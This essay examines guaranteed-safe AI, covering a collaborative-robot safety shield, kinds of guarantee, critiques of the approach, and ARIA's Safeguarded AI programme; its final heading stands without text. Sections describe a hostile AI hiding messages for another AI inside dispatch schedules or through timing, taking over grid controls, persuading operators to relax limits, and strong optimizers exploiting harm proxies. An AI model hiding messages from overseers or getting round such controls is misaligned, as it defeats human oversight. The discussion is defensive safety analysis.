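# Restricting guaranteed-safe AI to cyber-physical domains with measurable harms

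## What is a guarantee built from a world model, a specification and a verifier?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that equip an AI system with a quantitative guarantee about its effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines the family by three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states formally, in the variables of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes whether, or with what probability, the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The verifier also produces a certificate, such as a proof, that a trusted program short enough for people to read can check, even though finding it may take an enormous search by untrusted software.

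Developers mostly judge AI systems by running them on many inputs and looking for failures. The kind of guarantee Dalrymple and co-authors propose would also cover inputs that nobody tried. One strategy is to seek such guarantees only for cyber-physical systems whose harms instruments can measure. In cyber-physical systems, software interacts with physical or operational processes, such as those of a power grid. A research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began with a similar strategy.

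### A robot that must not press too hard

The owner of a robot arm that shares a table with a worker wants it never to hurt her, but equations of motion have no variable for "hurt", so someone has to define it in terms of a physical quantity such as force. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces how ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots, does this. The thresholds come largely from the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed an instrument against 29 body regions of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force at which pain began. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice that force.

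A force limit is awkward for a robot, which controls its own speed and not the force on somebody's hand. The conversion treats the collision as two masses joined by a spring. The robot has an effective mass M, the body part has an effective mass m, and the tissue between them has stiffness k. The arm arrives at speed v, the tissue compresses, and at the moment of greatest compression both masses move together. The kinetic energy lost by then sits in the tissue, and it must not exceed the energy that the tissue stores at the maximum tolerable force F:

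½ · Mm/(M + m) · v² ≤ F²/2k

Solving for v gives a speed limit. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer et al., 2024) gives an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the point of contact for a real arm, a mass of 0.6 kg for a hand, and a limit of 0.49 joules for blunt contact with a hand. With those values, the arm may move at up to about 1.4 metres per second if the hand is free to recoil. If the hand is trapped against the table, it behaves like an infinite mass because it cannot recoil, and the limit drops to about 0.5 metres per second.

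Some specifications need no world model. "The controller never commands a speed above 0.25 metres per second" concerns only the controller's outputs, so a verifier can check it by examining the program. "No contact puts more than 0.49 joules into a hand" concerns an outcome, which also depends on the arm's mass, the hand's position and whether there is a table behind it. A robot can meet a speed specification and still violate a contact specification. The robot standard includes a reduced-speed mode that treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, but Thumm and colleagues object that a heavy robot, or one with a sharp tool, can breach the force thresholds at that speed. Even their own 4.26 kg arm carries 0.13 joules at 0.25 metres per second, which is above the 0.11-joule limit for a face.

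Their alternative, SARA shield, has all three components. The specification is a table of energy limits by body part and tool shape. The world model describes the arm's motion, the fixed objects around it and the places each part of the worker's body could reach. The verifier runs in every control cycle, about 167 times a second. It takes one step of the controller's proposed movement, adds a full braking manoeuvre, and computes every position the arm and the worker could occupy in that time. If they cannot touch, or if the arm will be slow enough to meet the energy limits wherever they can, the arm takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. Since the arm starts at rest and always has a verified way to stop, every later step is safe by induction. The controller can be a neural network that nobody can analyse, because the shield checks only the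 proposed movements.

### Kinds of guarantee

SARA shield offers the strongest kind of guarantee, a full proof that the contact energy stays below the limit for every human movement the model allows. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", so the guarantee holds only if those assumptions do.

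A bound on probability is weaker than a full proof. For the robot, the bound might be that the chance of an excessive contact in any hour is at most one in a million. The world model must then assign probabilities to the worker's movements, which the full proof did not require. Makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors already work to numerical risk bounds, and the Singapore document presents this as the standard to aim for. It also says that current methods could not give strong assurances of this kind about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models.

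An even weaker guarantee is an estimate that converges on the true probability as computation grows. A verifier could simulate the workplace repeatedly and count the bad contacts. If the true chance is one in a million per run, it takes around a hundred million runs to bring the typical error down to 10% of that chance. However many runs the verifier completes, the estimate could still be too low.

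Dalrymple and co-authors grade each of the three components on its own scale. They grade a world model by how explicit it is and how far people can inspect and validate it, a specification by how fully it formalizes what people care about, and a verifier by the strength of its evidence, from no quantitative guarantee up to proof. A project can therefore rank high on one scale and low on another. SARA shield, for example, has a rigorous verifier but a very narrow specification, which covers the energy of a collision and nothing else about working next to a robot.

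### Every guarantee is relative to its model

A proof about the model applies to the workplace only as far as the model fits it. The proof by Thumm and colleagues requires that sensors locate the worker within a known error and delay, and that no part of her body approach faster than 1.6 metres per second, a figure they take from an existing safety standard. It also requires that the arm follow its planned path within a known tolerance, and that the system have information about every object against which it could trap someone.

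They also assume that the worker does not actively move into a harmful contact. This is a significant exclusion, because a contact can exceed the limit even when the robot has done everything right. A 0.6 kg hand that hits a braked, immovable arm at the permitted 1.6 metres per second carries about 0.77 joules, well over the limit of 0.49. Zanella and colleagues cite the same case, a person running into a stationary robot, as a reason to doubt that safety can be a property of the robot alone.

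A wrong parameter can undermine a guarantee in a way that is harder to notice. ISO/TS 15066 approximates a robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus the load it carries, but the true value changes with the arm's posture and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula gives too high a speed limit when the true mass is larger than the approximation. The derivation is still valid, and a verifier would accept it.

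Experiments can partly test how well the model fits the world. Thumm and colleagues drove their robot arm into a force sensor a hundred times, across four tool shapes and five body parts, and no reading exceeded its limit. However, they entered the position of the "human" by hand, so the trials tested the collision physics and the braking but not the sensing assumption. A hundred trials without a failure, if independent, also rule out only failure rates above roughly 3%, with 95% confidence. The case for the shield therefore has to rest mainly on the proof and on separate evidence for each assumption.

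The difficulty grows when a machine learns the world model from data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates. One remedy is to learn models whose error people can measure. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites early results of this kind and argues for models that are both predictive and open to formal analysis. The verifier can subtract the model's error from the safety limit only if the size of that error is known. For example, if the model may understate contact energy by up to 0.1 joules, the arm has to stay below 0.39 joules instead of 0.49.

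### Small errors over many steps

Dalrymple and co-authors use a short calculation to show how demanding "accurate enough" is. If each step has an independent chance ε of error, the chance that n steps all pass without one is (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.0001, so that the system is right 99.99% of the time, and n = 10,000, that chance is about 0.37, so the system will probably make at least one error.

At the shield's control rate, 10,000 steps take one minute, so an eight-hour shift has about 4.8 million. For a 99% chance of finishing the shift without an error, the chance of error per step would have to be about two in a billion.

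Real errors are rarely independent. A camera that loses sight of the worker in one cycle will probably do so in the next, and when errors cluster, the chance of an error-free shift is higher than the formula gives. But an engineer who knows nothing about the dependence can use only the sum of the separate risks, n times ε, as an upper bound on the chance of any failure. For the numbers above, that sum is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

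The argument is a reason to doubt any safety case that rests on a low error rate per step, and to prefer a proof that covers all steps together. The induction behind SARA shield adds no error of its own as the number of steps grows, but its assumptions still have to hold in every cycle, so any chance that a sensor exceeds its stated error accumulates from cycle to cycle.

### Uncertainty about the model, and about people

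Nobody knows for certain which world model is correct, and a guarantee can account for this uncertainty in two broad ways. The Bayesian way gives each candidate model a probability, updates the probabilities as data arrive, and uses them to calculate a weighted average of the models' risk estimates. Suppose the chance of a harmful contact per shift is 1, 10 or 1,000 in a million under three models of the worker, which have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The weighted average is about 12 in a million, so the robot passes if the limit is 100 in a million.

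Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which no single probability can be assigned. Under this kind of uncertainty, a guarantee has to hold for every case in a set. If there is no basis for the weights of 90, 9 and 1, the third model counts in full. Its chance of 1,000 in a million is ten times the limit, so the same robot fails.

A credal set can combine the two. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) defines it as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest values that any distribution in the set gives it, and a cautious specification limits the upper one. An AI system can likewise choose actions by ranking them by their worst expected result across the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*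 (2026) describes such credal-set methods and develops a closely related one.

The Knightian treatment is attractive for human behaviour because it needs no psychology. SARA shield does not model what the worker wants or where she will reach next. It assumes that each part of her body can move in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second, and checks the robot arm against all of those movements. That speed is a convention, since a person can punch faster, but there is a physical limit to how fast people can move.

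Larger sets reduce performance. Thumm and colleagues replayed the recorded movements of six people against several methods of controlling a robot arm, four of which are provably safe under the same assumptions. A rule that stopped the arm whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres of its base let it complete 6.8% of the path it would have covered unrestricted. A method that computed where the worker could reach, and stopped the arm only before a possible contact, let it complete 59.2%. SARA shield, which permits gentle contact, reached 82.3% when it treated every contact as one that could trap a hand, and 92.6% when it calculated where trapping was possible. Most of the difference in usefulness came from how much the designers knew about the physics.

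### What a domain must supply

- **Measurable variables.** The specification has to refer to quantities that instruments can track, with a known error. The robot has position, speed, mass and force.
- **Known dynamics.** There must be a model of how actions change those variables, with bounds on its error and on whatever it leaves open, including what people may do. For the robot this is mechanics plus a top speed for human bodies.
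- **An agreed limit.** Somebody has to decide how much is too much. Zanella and colleagues note that safety could mean the absence of injury or, more strictly, the absence of pain, and that it is unclear whether a system with a small but nonzero chance of harm counts as safe. ISO/TS 15066 settles the matter for collaborative robots by starting from the onset of pain, with limits that its own text describes as resting on a restricted set of experiments and open to revision.

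## Why confine such guarantees to physical systems?

A guarantee needs measurable variables, known dynamics and agreed limits, and physical systems often have these. Most arguments for the restriction start from one of these advantages. Others concern what an AI system could do to people through its outputs, and what people will believe when they hear the word "guaranteed".

### People are harder to model than machines

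Engineers could write down how a robot arm moves long before neural networks controlled one. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) expect handwritten world models to work where the environment is known or controllable, as with aircraft controllers. They concede that writing a model by hand may be impossible for an AI system that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, in which case a machine would have to learn the model. They also doubt that we can assume a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

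One way to handle unpredictable human behavior is to have the verifier check everything a person might do, as the robot shield does with the worker's movements. This works for the shield because a person can only move so far in a fraction of a second. Possible responses to a paragraph of advice have no comparable limit, and could include selling a house or stopping a medicine. A verifier that had to show that every possible response was safe would reject nearly every paragraph.

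However, physical systems are not always easier to model than social ones. Ecosystems are physical, yet the authors list them among the hard cases. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Crowds, though social, can be easier to predict than individuals. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She considers it best suited to domains with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, and less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers averages those actions out.

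If each of a million households independently has a 1% chance of switching on a kettle in a given minute, about 10,000 will do so, and the typical deviation is only about 100. The deviation is this small because the households act independently. A popular television broadcast can make them act together, and so could an AI system that gave a million people the same advice.

### Limits that instruments can check

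Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Specifying this directly would take a very detailed world model, because the result of advice can depend on many facts about the person who follows it. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. Even then, people would disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a chatbot harms a man by talking him out of starting a risky business. Dalrymple and colleagues see similar problems in requiring that an AI system never lie, or that it always follow instructions.

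A power line has a rated current, and an ammeter shows whether the line exceeded it. Such measurements prevent most arguments about whether a violation occurred, but people still have to choose the rating and debate how much risk to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to set the acceptable risk for guaranteed-safe systems in general, including physical ones.

Specifying the whole system instead of a single component can also help. Nobody can state formally what it means for a car's camera software to recognize a pedestrian in every possible image, but "the car does not hit anyone" is a usable requirement for the car. This works because a collision is a clear physical event, whereas a conversation does not end in an equally clear one.

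### Goodhart's law

A developer could give the chatbot a measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of complaints. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a proxy can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it when an AI system optimizes for the proxy. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate, especially when it governs an AI system with strong planning abilities.

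A proxy that is tolerable for a weak optimizer can be useless for a strong one. Suppose one in 10,000 plans that satisfy the proxy does harm that the proxy does not record, and these plans are the most profitable because ignoring the harm saves money. An optimizer that draws 100 plans at random and takes the most profitable has about a 1% chance of choosing a harmful one. An optimizer that compares 100,000 plans will almost certainly choose one.

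Physical quantities tend to be better proxies for harm because they are closer to the injury. Contact force is a much tighter proxy for a bruised hand than complaints are for bad advice. It also helps if a specification can be satisfied completely, as Dalrymple and colleagues require, because an AI system then gains nothing by pushing the measure further. Ammann likewise describes a safety specification as defining states that the system must not enter, with performance specified separately.

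A controller that maximizes output subject to a temperature limit will still often run right at the limit, and nothing in its objective steers it away from harms that the specification leaves out. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to use proxies that closely track harm and specifications that are complete. Physical domains make these easier to get but don't guarantee them.

### What a dispatch schedule can carry

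A system that may output only dispatch schedules, which set how much power each generator produces and when, has few means of persuading anyone, whereas a chatbot can flatter, threaten or deceive. This is probably the best practical argument for the restriction, because developers can limit the output format instead of relying on a theory of human psychology.

Even a narrow format can hold a lot of information. A day's schedule for 100 generators in 48 half-hour periods, with each output set to the nearest percent, contains 4,800 numbers. That is about 32,000 bits, or roughly 4,000 characters of text. A human operator would probably not notice a message hidden there, but another AI system could read it.

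To guard against hidden messages, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI system's solution is correct and that no other solution is. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. Where proving uniqueness is too hard, she would accept an upper bound on the information in the choice. For a grid, the specification would have to define a single best schedule, with a rule for breaking ties.

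Commenters under her essay objected that the time or energy the system takes to answer could also carry information, and that single bits add up over many uses. Nobody knows how many bits from a hostile AI a person can safely receive. One commenter asked how anyone could construct a sound approximation of human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work would remain if AI systems did only tasks with provably sound and unique answers. Nobody in the discussion gave a figure. Control room operators will also want to know why the system chose a schedule, and an explanation in ordinary language can carry the kind of information that the restricted format was meant to block.

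### False confidence, and the authors' reply

An overstated guarantee can itself do harm if it leads people to drop other precautions. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives an example from computer memory. A proof based on the circuit diagram might show that no program can alter a protected memory cell. But in a "rowhammer" attack, a program alters the cell without writing to it, by rapidly changing the cells on either side and causing an electromagnetic disturbance.

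The memory chip example is a warning about guarantees in every domain, because a memory chip is about as physical and well understood as an engineered system gets. Someone who favours the restriction can still say that a mistaken guarantee about a chatbot would be worse, because no instrument would reveal the mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. They describe a proposal to build upwards from sensors and processors that have their own physics-based proofs, along with a protocol that would reveal tampering. That would close known gaps, but the proofs would still depend on a model of the hardware.

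Their general reply is that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers testing, since testers also assume that deployment will resemble the test. But stating an assumption does not make it true, so a chatbot guarantee based on an explicit but poor model of its users would still be worth very little.

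They also point out that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans very reliably. If an AI can do that, they argue, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. However, a verifier's model has to be good enough to rule out every harmful plan, while an attacker's model only has to be good enough to find one that works, and the attacker may be able to try again after a failure.

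### Doubts about physical guarantees

Some critics doubt guarantees even for physical systems. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes repeatedly, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee of a successful landing or against a defective transistor. He adds that a proof about the world would need detailed data on initial conditions and would cover short periods at best. He does not expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, strong guarantees that drones will never harm people, or chatbots that provably never misinform.

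Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. It can correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself, and that is often enough for a safety limit. She also thinks guarantees over short periods are useful. A verifier can check whether a simpler backup controller could still return the system to safety a step or two from now and, if not, give the backup control before then. The robot shield works in much the same way. It shows that proofs can cover physical outcomes, but its list of assumptions also supports Dickson's point.

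DNA synthesis is a harder case. According to Ammann, Dickson believes only a molecular simulation of an entire body could predict how virulent a virus is. Ammann replies that a guarantee against infection needs much less. One would model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, and check whether any interaction lets the virus in. This test would reject some helpful gene therapies. A sequence that codes for a toxin could also be dangerous without infecting anyone.

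In a comment under Ammann's essay, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, proposes avoiding the biology altogether. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would make only those. This property is much easier to prove because it concerns only the machine's output. Whether the permitted sequences are safe would then depend on the board.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and favours a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. Ammann quotes his view that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about, and largely agrees. Ammann's approach, like the robot shield, checks the network's outputs rather than the network itself.

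A comment under her essay, apparently also by Hatfield-Dodds, is harsher. It calls the agenda "vaporware", asks for a demonstration project, and dismisses the idea that anyone can find approximations of the world that are both sound and informative. It also calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless with a real guarantee. This last objection seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the world model fits, and the monitor checks whether it does. The word "guarantee" makes the objection understandable, though, and one supporter of the agenda in the same discussion calls the name "guaranteed-safe AI" a misnomer.

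The comment's more serious complaint is that advocates cite well-understood closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of current or near-future AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann accepts the narrow scope. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, and names electrical grids, supply chains and research processes as good fits. She hopes that one workflow could produce many narrow applications that together cover a wide range of uses.

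How much these guarantees can cover depends on whether AI can speed up the work. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs, but he thinks modelling and specification are among the hardest parts, and that help with those may come only from systems that are already too dangerous. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft and criticize models under human supervision. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, forecasts that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. If he is right, that supports Ammann's view for proofs about code. It is weaker evidence for power grids, where someone also has to check that the model matches the grid.

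### Hardened infrastructure as indirect protection

Ammann also argues that narrow guarantees are important because they could limit the damage from AI systems that have no guarantees. A hostile or faulty AI needs some way to act on the world. If it took over a control-room computer, it might order many circuit breakers to open at once. If the breakers accepted only commands with a valid safety certificate, taking over the computer would not be enough to open them. This protection does not depend on what the attacker wants, so it could work even if no one has solved the problem of giving AI systems good goals. Dalrymple and colleagues say it would be especially valuable for water supply, power grids, nuclear plants, dams and communications.

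The argument needs more than safe AI controllers. A proof that a controller will keep the grid within its limits covers the controller's own actions, but not those of an intruder who bypasses it. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind ARIA's programme, asks that specifications focus particularly on harm from within the system. Protection from intruders has to come from other items on Ammann's list, such as verified hardware and software without exploitable bugs. Her evidence includes seL4, the formally verified core of an operating system, which is good evidence but concerns software rather than a physical system.

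One commenter objected that better software security would be welcome but is "not really an AI safety agenda". Others replied that it could stop people from stealing powerful models and help contain untrusted AI systems. Both replies seem right, and they make secure software valuable even if no one verifies a grid controller.

Hardening doesn't stop an AI from acting through people with legitimate authority, because a gate enforces whatever specification its owners give it. If an AI persuades a utility's managers to relax a limit, the gate will enforce the relaxed limit.

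### ARIA's game-theoretic argument

ARIA has since changed the programme's direction, but Dalrymple's original thesis explains how a few narrow applications were meant to affect AI development as a whole. It models two players who compete to develop advanced AI. Each can follow the mainstream path or a safer one, on which it uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the period of acute risk is over. The safer path takes T years. During those years the player gets only a fraction α₀ of the economic value of unrestricted AI, and afterwards it gets the full value. With a yearly discount factor γ, the share of total value it keeps is

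α = γ^T + α₀(1 − γ^T)

Dalrymple discounts at 5.33% a year, so the discount factor γ is 1/1.0533. If the safer path takes 10 years and retains 16.9% of the value in the meantime, α is about 66%.

A player who defects while the other stays on the safer path will almost certainly win the race. Winning is worth 1 without an accident and 0 with one. Dalrymple assumes a 50% chance of an accident on the mainstream path, because that is the least confident assumption, so defecting is worth about 0.5. If we ignore the smaller accident risk on the safer path, a player who expects the other to cooperate should also cooperate when α is above about 50%.

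| Situation in the thesis | Years needed | Value retained meanwhile | Resulting α | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perception | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag hunt |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 17% to 20% | 66% to 68% | Stag hunt |

In a deadlock, both players prefer racing to joint restraint. In a stag hunt, each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. A prisoner's dilemma falls between the two, since both players would gain from joint restraint but each gains more by defecting. The table's last row shows a range because the figures differ between parts of the thesis.

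Time matters far more than retained value in this model. If the safer path takes 13 years, α is 54% when 6% of the value is retained and 52% when 3% is. If it takes 30 years, the figures are 26% and 23%. This is why the thesis's target could be as low as 5% of unrestricted AI's value, provided that the work took less than 15 years. Grid control and logistics applications would not have to replace general-purpose AI, but they would have to produce some economic value in the meantime and give people reason to believe that the wait would be short.

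The result depends heavily on the players' beliefs. A player who puts the accident risk at 30% values defection at 70%, more than the 66% from the successful case, and so would defect. If the same player were more patient, with a discount rate of 1%, which Dalrymple also tries, α would rise to about 92% and the player would cooperate. Even in a stag hunt, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so each player also needs a reason to trust the other. The model has only two players, and trust would be harder to establish among many.

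### What if unrestricted systems stay in use?

On the safer path in Dalrymple's model, a player uses superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. A successful grid controller does not bring this about, because other AI systems remain on the market. Unless developers agree to hold back, a few infrastructure systems will have guarantees while people keep using general-purpose AI for everything else.

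The thesis promises to make frontier AI usable where reliability is important, "beyond entertainment, media, advertising, and sales". Much of the business in those four industries is influencing what people believe, want and buy. Dalrymple and colleagues list disinformation, unfair treatment of groups, surveillance and the centralization of economic or political power among the more immediate risks of AI. AI systems could contribute to all of these even if every circuit breaker and DNA synthesizer stayed within its verified limits.

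Such influence can also affect the infrastructure. If AI-generated reports of a fuel shortage persuade a million people to fill their tanks on the same day, a supply chain can run out of fuel despite a guarantee that assumed customers buy independently. The proof would still be valid, but one of its assumptions would have failed because of an AI system that the guarantee didn't cover.

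## Which domains did ARIA's programme choose, and what has it changed since?

ARIA has backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted it to end with a working demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. A safeguard called a "gatekeeper" would let the AI system act only within verified limits.

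### Seven criteria for a first demonstration

In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple lists seven criteria for application areas. They describe areas suitable for an early demonstration within the programme's few years, so they don't limit what guarantees could eventually cover.

Two of the criteria concern the science. An area should be "known in principle", meaning that it is difficult mainly because the system has very many parts, not because scientists lack consensus or sufficiently detailed measurements are hard to make. It should also be "predictable in principle", meaning that small errors about its starting state do not ruin the forecast.

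Another four are practical. The problem should come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to one whose solution would change the field, so that researchers can work their way up. AI's unreliability should be the reason it isn't already used. Operators should already have some way of handling the task, to provide a baseline to beat. The benefits should also be large. The target is hundreds of millions of pounds a year in Dalrymple's thesis, and a total value in the billions in ARIA's August 2024 call for applications.

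The last criterion is the absence of bias, or a plan to deal with it. According to a footnote, transparency is not enough because in areas such as crime or social outcomes, the free parameters and structure of even a fully inspectable model can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 offences a year, but the police record 30% of them in one district and 10% in the other. A model fitted to police records will estimate three times as much crime in the first district. It will predict future records well if policing stays the same, and a verifier could correctly prove that a patrol schedule meets a specification relative to the model, even though the schedule would be unfair. But this criterion does not exclude social domains outright, since an applicant with a credible plan for handling the bias could still pass.

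### Was quantifiable harm ever a test?

None of the seven criteria requires harm to be quantifiable, and neither the 2024 call nor the second thesis of 2026 adds that requirement. The measurement criterion comes closest, but it is about measuring the phenomenon rather than the harm. For example, a delivery company can track every van to within a few metres without knowing how tired the drivers are.

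Harm is addressed later, in the specification. Dalrymple's example puts an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. If a storm would have cut off a hospital anyway, the outage does not count against the controller. The idea is sensible, but it depends on what "nothing" means. If it means that nobody balances the grid, almost everyone would lose power anyway, so hardly any outage would count against the controller. The designers would have to compare the controller with the existing control system instead.

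ARIA's stated reason for concentrating on cyber-physical domains also had little to do with harm. In the 2024 call, ARIA described verified software as highly suitable for a simplified gatekeeper, because the world model is already implicit in the logic of the specification. But ARIA's mission is to change what people think is possible, and it thought the AI community already considered verified software possible and valuable. It therefore originally left out verified software because it looked too easy compared with physical systems. People who argue for restricting guarantees to physical domains mostly want to exclude things that look too hard.

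### Areas that are only partly physical

Many of the areas ARIA said it was exploring fit the restriction well, such as power dispatch, railway signals, bioreactors, water systems and aircraft. Others fit it badly. Dalrymple's thesis lists complex business processes and R&D planning, from short projects to long-term portfolios. The call adds construction scheduling, risk management and personalised educational curricula. If a curriculum planner fails, a child learns less than she could have, which no physical instrument records.

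Some of the listed areas also fit the criteria poorly. Weather is the textbook example of sensitivity to initial conditions, so it can meet the predictability criterion only for forecasts over days. A long-term research portfolio depends on unsolved scientific problems almost by definition. ARIA presented the areas as possibilities and left the choice to the review of proposals, so the list is weak evidence of what Dalrymple thought a guarantee could cover. The list does show that he had no rule against non-physical domains.

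The programme also funded six sociotechnical projects, including one by the Meaning Alignment Institute on better formal models of society.

### What the funded projects produced

ARIA set aside £5.4 million for a first phase, in which about ten teams would spend 12 to 15 months studying what customers needed, finding data and writing models by hand. A second phase would pay two to four teams to build a proof of concept and then a deployable product. The stretch goal was for an operator to be using one of these products in practice by 2028.

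The University of Oxford reported in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) that nine teams across the UK received funding. Oxford researchers led two of the projects, only one of which concerns a physical system.

That project, SAGEflex, is about coordinating millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. Central control of so many devices would take too much computation and communication. The team therefore used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn by trial and error to make local decisions that work well together. Grid operators have not adopted this technique because it lacks safety guarantees. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page lists the project as running from February 2025 to May 2026.

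Oxford's Power Systems Architecture Lab (PSAL) lists two main outputs in *ARIA SAGEflex*. One is a learning method for coordinating many devices under network constraints and uncertainty. The other is a demonstration that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by using a learned controller to cap their processors' power in real time. The lab does not claim a formal guarantee for either. One of its aims was to prepare its platform for ARIA's gatekeeper, which other teams were supposed to supply.

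Oxford's second project concerns business process intelligence, the analysis of how work such as orders or claims moves through an organisation. Nobuko Yoshida, Dave Parker and colleagues planned to describe these processes as probabilistic models and analyse them with PRISM, a tool that computes the probability of specified events in a model. Suppose an automated system sends 2% of insurance claims to the wrong department, and staff never find one in ten of those. The model gives a 0.2% chance that a claim is lost, which a verifier can compare with an agreed limit. The numbers could be as exact as those for a robot arm, although the harm is a lost payment rather than an injury.

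The start-up HASH leads a third project, SAILS, which studies pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models and identified the most promising applications. Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, wrote in May 2026 that the company was running pilots in chemical and biopharmaceutical supply chains and manufacturing, and was looking for partners in other industries. Vilkinsons was describing the company's own product, and presented probabilistic proofs of safety as something HASH hopes to provide.

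These results are roughly what the first phase required. The second phase was meant to produce a verified controller in operation, so the lack of one is not a failure of the teams.

### Why ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand

The gatekeeper depended on separate machine-learning research. Its researchers would have adapted frontier models to help experts write world models, to reason coherently about those models, to check proposed actions against a specification and to train controllers that a verifier could certify. ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. It then opened a competition for a single £18 million grant, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

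ARIA never awarded the grant. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues shortly before the deadline that he would more likely than not choose no team. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive without it. ARIA's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped, and they did.

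This reasoning is strongest for finding proofs. A general-purpose model can search for a proof, and a small trusted program will reject it if it is wrong, so it hardly matters who trained the model or why. The reasoning is weaker for world models, because no program can check whether a description of a supply chain leaves out something important. Vilkinsons writes that HASH is still investing in machine learning for world models because the question matters, even though ARIA has stepped back from it.

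Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme from the start, has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he has become its technical adviser. In her second thesis, published in May 2026, she concedes that how much AI can help still depends on how reliable and aligned it is. She leaves open whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. She also notes that as machines produce more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

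### A substitute that came too late

ARIA next dropped the second phase of applications. The projects already under way could finish, and it considered extending a few of them.

ARIA explains on its programme page that the demonstrations were meant to show a way of deploying AI with far less risk than giving the public a general-purpose chat interface. This was worth doing while there was hope that developers might keep the most dangerous systems off the open market, but ARIA now considers that hope falsified. A verified grid controller may still be useful to a grid operator, but it can't serve as an alternative to releasing powerful models that companies have already released.

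Ammann draws the same conclusion about governments, judging that they are now less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. The first thesis aimed at this international consensus, and Dalrymple supported it with his model of two competing developers. The programme's main aim is now societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand unverified AI systems. Hardened infrastructure, a secondary benefit in the original plan, is now nearly central to the programme.

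None of these reasons is evidence about whether guarantees work in physical domains. ARIA decided that the decisive test, such as building a gatekeeper for a power grid, would come too late to affect how companies deploy AI, so it ended one of the few well-funded attempts to find out before running that test.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | One grant of £18m | Cancelled the grant and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof |
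| Applications, first phase | £5.4m for about 10 teams | Funded nine teams and let their projects finish |
| Applications, second phase | £8.2m or £8.4m (the call gives both) for 2 to 4 teams | Dropped the call |
| Cybersecurity | No separate call | Opened a £20m call in May 2026 |

### Software first

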